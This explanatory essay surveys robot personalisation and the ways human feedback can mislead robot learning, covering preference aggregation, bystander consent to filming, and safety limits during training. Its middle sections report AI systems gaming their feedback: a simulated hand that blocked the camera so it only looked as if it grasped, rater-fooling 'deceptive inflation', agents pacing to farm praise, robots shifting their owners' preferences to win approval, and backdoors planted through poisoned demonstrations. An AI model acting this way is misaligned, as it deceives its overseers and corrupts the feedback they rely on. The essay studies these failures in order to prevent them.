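*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that keeps people's reasons, which the rules above discard. In the paper's case study, an assistive robot mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things during a test of the recipient's frailty.

Each preference is an argument with a base score between 0 and 1. Other arguments, which may come from the users or from what the robot observes, support or attack it. The net support E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers. If E is positive,

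strength = base + (1 − base) · E² / (1 + E²)

and otherwise

strength = base − base · E² / (1 + E²)

In the hallway example, suppose both routes start with a strength of 0.5. Two residents each argue "I'm in a hurry", which supports the fast route and attacks the slow one with a strength of 0.4. The neighbour argues "I could get burned", which supports the slow route and attacks the fast one with a strength of 0.9. For the fast route, support minus attack is E = 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1, so its strength falls to 0.495. The slow route rises to 0.505 and narrowly wins.

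Now the robot's camera shows that the neighbour has gone indoors. If this observation has a strength of 0.9 and attacks the neighbour's argument, that argument drops to about 0.50 and the fast route comes out ahead, 0.54 to 0.46. The robot has changed its decision without retraining, and anyone can trace the change to the observation that the hallway is empty.

The main weakness is the scores. If a third resident is also in a hurry, the fast route wins by 0.54 to 0.46 even with the neighbour standing there, because several weak reasons can together outweigh a strong one. No argument can veto an option, because an attack weakens the option but never reduces it to zero. Civit and colleagues varied the base scores and found that the outcome depends on them. They defend the method as transparent, and doubt that a language model should settle such conflicts alone, because its biases would be hard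 to see. By contrast, a patient can dispute a score of 0.4 if someone shows it to them.

### Cars that drive like their passengers

Giving each person a separate policy avoids having to combine preferences. This suits tastes such as mug height if the robot knows whom it is serving, although a robot may also change what people want. It doesn't help when the same movement affects several people, as it always does on a road.

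*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) personalised a driving model for 30 people. Each filled in a questionnaire and drove 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The system, DMW, learned to turn a written profile into a list of numbers that matched how that person drove. One vision-language-action model could then serve everybody, including drivers it had not been trained on. Passengers can also give instructions such as "I'm late for work".

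To test the match, the researchers grouped drivers by style and checked how often DMW's runs fell into the right group. The rate was 92% for two drivers from the training data and 83% for two new ones, compared with 25% to 58% for an earlier method. Ten evaluators also rated similarity to each driver on a 10-point scale. DMW's average ratings were 7.8 to 8.7, and the earlier method's were 3.5 to 6.2.

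Those are large gains in imitation, but passengers may not want a car that drives as they do. Basu and colleagues found in 2017 that people preferred a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they did.

Other road users enter DMW's instruction training through one term of the reward:

reward = w_s · safety + w_e · efficiency + w_c · comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to a collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A language model proposes the weights and thresholds for each instruction, within set bounds for each style, and experts review them. For example, the threshold might be 3 seconds for a cautious instruction and 1.5 for an aggressive one. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres away has 2 seconds left. It would get the full safety reward under the aggressive instruction and none under the cautious one, though the pedestrian is in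 the same danger either way.

In the simulator, aggressive instructions scored 19% higher than conservative ones for efficiency, but the share of successful routes fell from 71.6% to 67.4%. When the researchers fixed the reward weights, success stayed at about 71% for both styles, but efficiency differed by less than 3%. So the version with a difference in style that passengers would notice also failed more often when they asked it to hurry. For one driver's profile, an aggressive instruction in emergency-braking scenarios raised the car's average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second, shortened the gap ahead from 18.9 to 17.1 metres, and lowered the driving score from 95 to 84.

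Wang and colleagues have not yet tested DMW on a real car, and nobody asked cyclists how its driving felt to them. A sensible compromise would be to set the same minimum safety margin for every driving style and let passengers choose any style that meets it.

### Asking the public about crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a public website launched in 2016, chose who should die in scenarios where a self-driving car couldn't avoid killing someone. The characters varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. Some were passengers and others were pedestrians, who might be crossing legally or illegally. In 2018 Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

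Most people spared humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences differed between three groups of countries:

- In the Eastern group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
- In the Southern group, which included much of Latin America, it was much stronger, but the preference for humans over pets was weaker.
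- The Western group covered North America and much of Europe.

People from more individualistic countries cared more about how many lives were saved. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

Noothigattu and colleagues turned such answers into training data in 2018. They fitted a preference model to each of 1.3 million respondents and used a vote among the models to decide new dilemmas. Such an average hides the differences that Awad and colleagues found, and a car would have to either apply a world average or switch to different ethical rules when it crossed a border.

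A more basic objection is that a car almost never knows that it must kill one of two people, and if it did, it would probably have too little control to choose. The data also contain only crashes that are already unavoidable, so a policy trained on them can't learn to brake two seconds earlier. The respondents were volunteers, disproportionately young, educated men, and the format forced them to discriminate. In 2020, when Bigman and Gray gave people the option of treating everyone equally, most wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by such characteristics.

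Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who worked on the original survey, reply that the dilemmas stand in for small decisions that cars constantly make. A car that keeps slightly further from lorries and slightly closer to cyclists moves some risk from its passengers to the cyclists, which affects who gets hurt over millions of journeys. They are right that this is an ethical choice, but that is a reason to ask people about passing distances. Waymo's ratings of ordinary and unusual driving come closer to doing so than the survey's dilemmas do.

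### The values a household robot starts with

A home robot's planner favours some values over others before any resident has trained it. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring these preferences. In one scene, water covers a hallway floor and a woman sits crying against the wall. The robot could mop up before someone slips or see to the woman first, and neither choice is simply correct.

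Collecting such conflicts in real homes would itself invade people's privacy, so the researchers generated them:

1. Take a person's profile from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries, and add a room and a time of day.
2. Have a language model write a scene in which a robot must decide what to do, and list everyone the decision affects.
3. Generate 17 possible actions, each meant to serve a different value, such as privacy or efficiency.
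4. Generate a first-person reaction to every action from each affected person, and work out from these which value the action serves.
5. Generate a picture of the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

Another model filtered the results at each stage, and one researcher spent about 30 hours checking the images. Of 16,000 candidate scenes, 8,707 remained, averaging about seven actions each.

A language model invented the affected people, so the benchmark can show which values a planner favours but not what real residents would want. The list of values is also slanted, because part of it comes from *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025), which reviewed 43 papers, all by researchers in North America and Western Europe. The rest comes from a 2019 study of how people in different cultures judge household robots.

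Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use, most of them with between two and eight billion parameters. In the first test, each model selected one action as the most appropriate. The researchers counted each choice as a win for that action's value over the values of the other actions, and computed Bradley-Terry scores from these wins. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) scored high. Privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low across several models.

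In the second test, a prompt specified which value the model should put first. The outcome depended on whether the model's own choice already served that value.

| Case | Correct choices, across the ten models | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt matched the model's default | 65% to 80% | About 35% |
| The prompt conflicted with it | 13% to 25% | About 20% |

Prompts that conflicted with the default therefore failed about 80% of the time, as often as guessing would. This was partly because the models misidentified which value an action served. But even when they identified it correctly, they chose the right action only 16% to 29% of the time. A resident who tells such a robot to put privacy first can't count on it to do so, even if it can identify the private option.

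Training fixed much of this. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 70% of the scenes, its accuracy on conflicting prompts rose from 18% to 78% in scenes left out of training. On questions from outside robotics, the gain was much smaller, from 48% to 54%. If a planner follows such prompts, it matters who writes them. The owner could tell it to put efficiency first while a guest is on a private phone call.

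### People in the recordings

Home robots carry cameras, so their training data may include people who were never asked for feedback. Abbo and colleagues list the invasion of bystanders' privacy as a consent problem.

Tau Robotics has sent humanoid cleaners into San Francisco homes since July 2026, with a person controlling each robot remotely. It had completed a couple of hundred cleanings by November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). The robots can vacuum and mop without help, but an operator performs the motions for jobs such as making beds. The operators also teach the robots. The company's chief executive, Alexander Koch, expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

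Tau tells customers on its website that recording isn't optional and calls the video "the training data", according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026). It trains its models on the footage without blurring faces. Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, adds that cameras on the robot's head and wrists record continuously, and that depth sensors capture the layout of the rooms. Tau keeps the recordings indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete them. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that the company also logs every movement the operator makes and takes a perpetual licence to the footage.

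The microphones are off, and the robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Tau promises not to sell personal information or use facial recognition. One operator watches live, but supervisors, engineers and contractors can also access the footage for certain purposes.

1X described a similar arrangement for its Neo robot in late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee in a virtual-reality headset would take over difficult chores and see through the robot's cameras. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said in an interview quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). Operators would need the owner's approval, and rings on the robot's ears would change colour while an operator was active. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X also promised to blur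 anyone who didn't wish to appear. This protects visitors only if they know about the cameras and speak up.

Footage can also spread further than anyone intended. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me* reports that at least 15 sensitive images from homes testing iRobot's vacuum cleaners reached contractors' private Facebook groups in 2020. They showed young children and a woman on the toilet. iRobot argued that the testers had agreed to let it use the video for training, but an adult's signature can hardly count as a child's consent.

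### What consent would require

Under European data-protection law, valid consent must be free, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it. Companies can sometimes rely on another legal basis. The law firm CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI* lists the questions companies face, including who is responsible for the data and when they may reuse operational recordings for training. Consent is still a useful standard because each of its requirements is hard to meet during a home visit.

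For a guest's consent to be informed, they would have to learn about the cameras, the remote operator and the training before coming in. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* recommends notices at the entrances to places where robots work, and a host could send the same information by text message. Specific consent would let the guest accept the cleaning but refuse the training, a choice that Tau doesn't offer even to its customers. How freely someone can refuse depends on their situation. A dinner guest can come another day, but a live-in carer may have nowhere else to go. Consent can be fully withdrawn only before the recording is used for training. Tau will delete a recording on request, but KTVU reports that it cannot remove the recording's effect on a model it has already trained.

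Children make this harder. A parent can give permission for their own child, but not for a visiting friend, whose parents may not know about the robot. An older child may also object to something a parent has allowed. The cautious default would be to exclude any recording with a child in it unless that child's parent has agreed and the child hasn't objected. But the system has to search the video for children before it can apply this rule.

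One way round this is to remove people from the images before they leave the robot. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* describes such redaction at a public demonstration, where the organisers also kept minors away from the machine. A family can't keep its children away from a robot at home. Redaction also removes information useful for training, because a blurred face no longer shows that the robot frightened someone. A system could keep the positions of people's bodies, which would at least show that somebody stepped back. Tau's refusal to use facial recognition protects visitors, but it also makes it harder to tell residents' feedback apart and give each resident their own policy.

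Bystanders could also have a direct way to object. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau's terms let anyone present stop a visit, although the customer may lose the fee. A guest can do this without creating an account or giving a name. If the company recorded these stops as a separate kind of feedback, it would start to learn what bothers people who never booked a cleaning.

Individual consent is barely possible on the street. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, which riders can read before they get in, says that the cabin camera is off by default and that the company learns from anonymous fleet data. Pedestrians have no similar chance to read the terms before the outside cameras film them, and a car can't practically stop to ask everyone it passes. They depend instead on rules about what the company may keep, how soon it must blur or delete it, and what it may train on.

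## How human feedback can teach a robot the wrong thing

Even if everyone a robot affects could give feedback, the robot might still learn the wrong thing from it. Some failures can begin with the first rating, while others develop over months as users get used to the robot and engineers keep retraining it on those users' reactions.

### Outcomes the rater can't see

The project that used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips also tried to teach a simulated hand to grasp a ball. People watched from a single camera angle. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Even attentive raters could have missed this, because it looked like a real grasp on their screens. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

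The lines dealt with one illusion. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory. Their rater sees part of a run, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the average over everything that might have happened:

apparent reward = Σ (rater's probability for a trajectory, given what they saw) × (reward of that trajectory)

Ordinary training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it produces the policy with the highest apparent reward.

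Suppose the coffee robot can pour in two ways. A slow pour in full view never spills but loses 2 points for time. A fast pour with the robot's back to the owner spills 80% of the time. If a spill loses 4 points, the fast pour is worth −3.2 on average. The owner sees only the robot's back, guesses a 10% chance of a spill, and rates the fast pour at −0.4, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more than the alternative. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

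A suspicious owner causes a different problem. Suppose the robot pours perfectly out of sight, but the owner assumes a 70% chance of a spill and judges the pour at −2.8. If the robot spends three seconds showing the owner the clean counter, it loses 1.5 points but appears to the owner to gain 1.3. This is overjustification, in which a policy does worse in order to correct the rater's low opinion of it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

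They prove that the learned policy must show at least one of these two faults if the rater's view of a given run is always the same and the policy that looks best isn't actually the best. The result extends to DPO.

One remedy is to train the system to account for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater, where the task was installing software rather than controlling a robot. Ordinary training failed in all four. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can't work when two outcomes always look identical to raters, because their answers then can't show how much better one is than the other. The method also requires knowing what each rater believes about the things they can't see.

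A more direct approach is to show more of the scene. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a general reward model on video from several cameras at once, because a single view often misses the fine detail of a task. The model was over 92.8% accurate at assessing progress, but it combined several improvements, so this figure doesn't show how much the extra views helped. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) reports that, in tests on a real robot arm, averaging a reward model's scores over two cameras raised its Kendall's tau for ranking progress only slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.87.

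Averaging scores smooths out random errors, but it can also hide a failure that only one camera shows. In *RMTL* (2026), scores from six cameras differed substantially for the same instant, and the system trained on their mean. If a grasp scores 0.9 from five views and 0.1 from the sixth, the only one that shows the gap between the fingers and the cup, the mean is still 0.77. Extra cameras also record more people who never agreed to be filmed.

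Automatic judges make similar mistakes. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that closed a gripper after judging that both fingers overlapped the sides of a pudding box. The side view shows that the box was offset from the fingers, so the gripper closed on nothing. The agent noticed the miss afterwards, but it used up its allowed steps on repeated attempts.

A robot's own sensors can also mislabel failures as successes. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated two tasks for a two-armed robot and varied the objects' positions and friction so that some runs failed. A simple check based on the robot's own movements passed 500 runs of each task, but 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed. A more careful analysis of joint speeds caught 97% of these false successes in cube transfer but only 65% in peg insertion, where a program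 that analyzed the final camera image caught 94%. Bedi expects joint data to do worse on real robots, because the simulated sensors had no noise. Fleet operators who replace people's success labels with the robots' own reports should therefore at least check the final image.

### Praise that makes pacing profitable

In an early experiment with a simulated robot, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that untrained teachers' feedback had a positive bias (*Reinforcement learning with human teachers*). Thomaz (2006) suggests that people may be trying to motivate the robot, or may feel that it ignores their criticism.

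Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so generous praise can backfire. Suppose the owner gives the coffee robot +1 for each step towards the desk and −0.5 for each step away. A step back followed by a step forward then earns half a point. If the desk is ten steps away, delivering the coffee earns 10 points and ends the run. A robot that stops after nine steps and shuffles back and forth has 9 points plus half a point for every round. After three rounds it has more points than the robot that delivered the coffee, and it can keep earning them for as long as the owner keeps pressing the buttons.

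People's feedback can reward a learner for going in circles. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of a garden. Participants rated single moves on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's ratings for a six-step loop that followed the path, cut back through the garden and ended where it began. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20. Nearly half the participants belonged to a group that tended to reward a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

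In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. When it walked the loop on the last day, 24 of them still gave it a positive total, and the average was +0.67.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes virtual dogs that ran standard reinforcement learning and backtracked to collect more praise, which people kept giving them. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) reports later experiments that again found a strong tendency to use praise to signal that an action was correct. A system that treats praise as a reward to maximize therefore misunderstands the teacher. The participants trained virtual dogs, but a robot with the same kind of algorithm would have the same incentive to backtrack.

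The remedy that best fits this evidence is to treat praise as information about an action, as TAMER and COACH do in different ways. Designers who want a reward for every step can also pay only for changes in progress:

step reward = γ · progress after the step − progress before it

Without the discount γ, the rewards around any loop add up to exactly zero, because the robot ends with the progress it started with. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding rewards of this form to a task's own reward doesn't change which policy is best. *Robo-Dopamine* applies the same principle to real robots. After the reward model had adapted to a new task from one demonstration, practice raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts. The protection depends on a consistent measure of progress. If the model gives the robot a higher score each time it returns to the same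 spot, the robot can again collect reward by pacing.

### Praise that fades as the robot improves

In the eight-day experiment, people also gave smaller rewards for the same correct steps as the dog got better, though the rewards stayed positive. They followed its progress closely, and their daily estimates of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with how reliably it had been programmed to choose the right move. Ho and colleagues suggest that some participants were weaning the dog off rewards.

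COACH allows for this while a person is training a robot live. Stored ratings are harder to handle because they lose their context. A reward model trained on months of ratings can make the same mistake as a TAMER agent and rank a clumsy early delivery above a perfect later one.

Engineers could record which version of the policy each rating applies to and use ratings only to rank runs from the same period. To link the rankings from different periods, they could ask people to compare a few old and new runs side by side, because someone who watches both judges them by the same standard.

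### Accidental cues

A reward model can predict people's choices very well and still have learned the wrong reason for them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with three simulated robots. A program with access to the true reward function supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers tested each reward model on comparisons that weren't in its training data, then used it to train a policy.

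| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% | To fold its arm and spin |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% | To move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% | To turn the end of its arm in circles |

In most of the feeding robot's training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Suppose it started 30 centimetres in front of the mouth and moved to 20, 10 and finally 0. The rule "a smaller number is better" ranks all of these positions correctly, but it gives an even higher score to a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, at −10. The comparisons contained few positions behind the mouth, so they did little to correct the rule. Reinforcement learning then searched for the highest score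 and found it there.

When the reward model couldn't detect the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant information. Noisy answers also seriously harmed performance, but the accuracy figures didn't reveal it. One model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

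Tien and colleagues tried several fixes. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, generally helped. So did giving the scratching robot's reward model a direct signal that a scratch had occurred, because the model had failed to learn this from positions and forces. Collecting new comparisons during training didn't solve the problem in a preliminary test. A penalty for straying from familiar situations made the policy worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

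*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a player can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, progress in robot videos usually rises with time, so a reward model can score well by estimating how late a frame comes. To prevent this, *AnyviewMeter* trains on clips that run backwards, freeze or step back partway through. Before any training on the three real tasks, the reward model's Kendall's tau on reversed clips was between 0.32 and 0.53. Training with the altered clips raised it to at least 0.85.

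Tan and colleagues address the unfamiliar situations themselves. Their model estimates progress once by measuring forwards from the start of the task and once by measuring backwards from the goal. The two estimates tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in strange ones, so the system trusts them according to

weight = exp(−α · (difference / average)²)

If the estimates are 0.62 and 0.58 and α is 2, the weight is about 0.99. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the weight falls to 0.14, and the system mostly keeps its previous estimate. This weighting looks more promising than a general penalty for novelty, but both estimates come from the same model and could share a mistake.

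In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) trained real robots with an automatic reward model. The model narrowed the gap to training with human-provided rewards, but the human rewards still worked better.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

To infer a reward from people's behavior, a robot needs a model of how they choose, and the usual model treats them as noisily rational. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much an error in that model can distort the inferred reward.

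In theory, an arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of a person can make the reward it infers badly wrong. One paper proves that this can happen for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the proof relies on a person who behaves very strangely. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1 just as the model predicts, except that for certain goals they give a billion times the usual weight to one tiny range, which happens to contain the only choice the robot observed.

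People are unlikely to be irrational at exactly the points in the robot's data. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition: once a change in what someone wants has made an action less attractive, more of the same change can't make it attractive again. They show that this isn't true of everyone, but where it holds, they prove that

average reward error ≤ (2 / c) · error in the model of the person

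The modelling error on the right measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and c depends on how strongly those choices respond to the reward. Halving the modelling error halves the worst possible reward error.

Their experiments support the optimistic result. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually blended in the real players' behaviour. As they did, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, and no small modelling error caused a large reward error.

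A large error in the robot's model of people can do more harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than people's irrationality did. A robot can allow for someone looking only a few steps ahead if it knows they do this, but otherwise it will conclude that they don't care about anything further away.

The coffee robot could easily make this kind of error. In the earlier example, a push took the owner 1 point of effort, and a robot that began with even odds treated the absence of a push as evidence that the owner didn't mind about the laptop. Suppose the owner has arthritis and a push actually takes 4 points, but the robot still assumes 1. After three runs without a push, the robot's probability that the owner minds falls from 50% to 2%, when it should fall only to 41%. The robot would then ignore the laptop because its owner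 finds pushing painful, which is a particularly bad mistake for an assistive robot.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that misjudge what a person could have done. If a shopper buys the flashier, more expensive of two packages because they had no way to assess the cheaper one, a robot that doesn't realize this will learn that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot treats the person's action as the worst one available and learns the opposite of what they want. Some wrong guesses about people's options do less harm than others, so designers who are unsure can favor the less harmful ones.

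The best-supported remedy is a better model of the person. For the arthritic owner, that could mean asking how hard it is to push the arm, or offering a button instead.

### Robots that change what people want

The methods so far treat preferences as fixed, but living with a robot may change them. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot that adapts to its user changes the user's behaviour, which can create new preferences. They think robots' physical presence makes them especially influential. In studies they cite, people followed health instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

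Their paper contains no experiment, and their claim that any change in behaviour creates new preferences goes further than this evidence, because people can go along with a robot without coming to like what it does. But the incentive they describe is easy to construct. Suppose the owner gives the coffee robot 1 point of approval for every day it takes the detour. If it crosses the laptop instead, the owner gives −1 a day for a month, then stops minding and gives 2 points a day for the speed. Over a year, the detour earns 365 points and crossing earns 640. A robot that maximizes approval over the whole year should therefore change its owner's preference by crossing the laptop every day.

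A robot that considered only today's approval would take the detour, but it would be bad at any task that takes planning. It could instead judge long-term plans by the preferences the owner had at the start. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed something similar for recommender systems, penalizing systems that shift users' preferences further than they would naturally move. But some changes are welcome. An owner who was afraid of the robot at first but has grown comfortable with it wouldn't want it to act on the old fear.

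### People who stop correcting

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety operator had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works.

Complacency also distorts training data. Suppose the coffee robot makes ten mistakes in its first 100 runs, and its attentive owner corrects nine of them. Six months later, it makes five mistakes per 100 runs, but the owner has come to trust it and corrects two. Uncorrected mistakes have risen from one to three, although the drop in corrections from nine to two looks like a large improvement. A method that treats silence as approval, as APO does, would now train on all three uncorrected mistakes as good behaviour.

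Operators make fewer corrections when they trust a robot, but also when they are tired at the end of a shift or have too many robots to watch. The record of corrections looks the same in either case. More retraining on those corrections won't reveal the problem, because they don't include the mistakes the operators missed.

The system needs to distinguish a person who watched and accepted what the robot did from one who didn't look. It could count silence as approval only when the person was facing the robot, though recording where people look is another intrusion. Engineers can also have someone review a random sample of runs that nobody corrected. In the example, a review of 100 such runs should turn up about three mistakes and show that the owner is missing most of them. Reviewers get tired too, so robot companies could test them by mixing recordings of known failures into their work,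 as airport security services test screeners by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images.

### New lessons that erase old ones

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on one task can damage another. Suppose a single weight w controls two skills. Carrying coffee works best at w = 2 and folding towels at w = 4, and the error on each skill is the squared distance from its best value. If engineers take a robot trained to carry coffee and retrain it only on towels, w moves from 2 to 4 and the error on coffee rises from 0 to 4. If they train it on both equally, w settles at 3 and each error is 1. A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find values that suit both skills, but only if the data still include both.

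Human feedback makes forgetting harder to prevent because people mostly correct what goes wrong. A skill that works well produces few corrections, so it may almost disappear from the new data. Rare skills are at the greatest risk. For example, a robot might gradually forget to stop for a crawling baby, and nobody would notice until a baby visited. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, copying what people did when they took over control caused this kind of forgetting.

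Replaying old data is the usual remedy, and FlowPRO and LWD both do it. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, helps when the old data are no longer available. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and it adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on weight i, so training can freely change weights with a low Fᵢ. Replay seems safer where the data exist, because it trains the old skill directly instead of relying on an estimate of which weights that skill needs. But it preserves old errors, and it conflicts with a visitor's request to delete a recording.

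### Feedback meant to do harm

Most bad feedback is an honest mistake, but some people may try to corrupt a robot's training on purpose. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers often train VLAs on demonstrations from varied and possibly unvetted sources. False demonstrations or labels can make a policy worse in general. They can also create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the robot may pass ordinary tests.

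Bad feedback does more harm when a fleet shares one policy, because one person's contribution can affect every robot. If 1,000 homes send ten ratings each and another account sends 10,000, that account supplies half of the data. A limit of ten ratings per account would reduce its share to about 0.1%. Companies can also have independent reviewers check a sample of the labels, and record where each piece of data came from so that they can remove a bad source and retrain without it.

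These defences can also exclude people whose experience is unusual. A filter that discards ratings for disagreeing with the majority would stop some attackers, but it could also discard the complaints of the only wheelchair user in the data.

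## Preventing harm while a robot learns and when its update is released

A robot that learns from feedback may cause damage while it is still learning, for example by carrying coffee over a guest's laptop until somebody objects. It may also finish training without an accident and then behave worse in a home where its old policy worked well. A fleet that keeps learning while it works faces both risks at once.

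### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward and gives it a separate limit. Each run earns a reward R and incurs a cost C, such as 1 for crossing a laptop and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that will

maximize average R, subject to average C ≤ d

where d is the amount of harm the designers will accept. With d = 0.01, the coffee robot may cross a laptop in one delivery out of 100.

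The usual way to solve this is to give the cost an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. In each round the policy trains to maximize R − λ · C, and then the weight changes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average C − d))

Here η sets the size of each change. The weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose the laptop route scores −5 and the detour −7, λ starts at 0, and η is 0.5. The robot crosses the laptop in every run of the first round, so λ rises by 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. After five rounds λ reaches 2.475, which exceeds the 2-point gap between the routes, and the robot switches to the detour. If a chair later blocks that detour and the remaining one scores −10, a robot with a fixed weight of 3 would cross the laptop again. Further training with the multiplier would raise λ past 5, and the robot would go around the laptop again. Designers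 no longer have to guess how many seconds of delay should count as much as crossing a laptop, and people outside the company can debate a limit of "one delivery in 100".

But the robot crossed the laptop in every delivery for five rounds before the weight λ was high enough to stop it. The limit applies only to averages, and only once training has settled. Training never quite settles in this example, because λ then falls by 0.005 a round and after about 95 rounds the robot crosses the laptop again. Over the long run, it crosses the laptop in about one round out of 100, on every delivery in that round, which meets the limit exactly. Real policies change more gradually, but they often swing somewhat around the limit.

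In 2025 Zhang and colleagues used constrained learning to train SafeVLA, a vision-language-action model. Their simulated household robot searched for objects and fetched them, and incurred a cost for unsafe behaviour such as knocking into fragile things. Compared with the best earlier method, SafeVLA reduced the total cost of violations by 83.58% and raised task success by 3.85%. These results are evidence about the finished policy, but because the robot learned in simulation, where collisions do no real damage, they don't show how to train one safely in a real kitchen.

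A constrained policy keeps harm within its limit only if the cost function measures the right harm and the robot's new surroundings resemble the ones it trained in. For example, if the cost function omits startling a child, a robot can repeatedly startle children and still have an average cost of zero.

### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that fail the check for safety. HAVA's filter, which substitutes the closest permitted action, is a simple shield. In the version Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, engineers write a safety rule in formal logic and supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. The shield then allows an action only if the robot can still follow the rule afterward, however the surroundings change within that model.

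The shield therefore has to act early. Suppose the robot's arm moves at 1 metre per second, the shield needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The arm travels 10 centimetres before the braking starts and another 10 during it, so the shield must start reacting while the arm is at least 20 centimetres from the laptop. If a person is walking towards the arm at 1.4 metres per second, they cover 42 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the arm takes to stop, and the required distance grows to 62 centimetres.

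Unlike a limit on average cost, a shield can protect the laptop on the first run. But it can also interfere with learning. The policy might propose moving the arm across the laptop, and the shield might steer the arm around it. If the system then credits the successful delivery to the proposal, the policy learns to keep proposing the same path. To prevent this, engineers can train the policy on the movement the shield chose, or subtract a penalty from the reward each time the shield intervenes.

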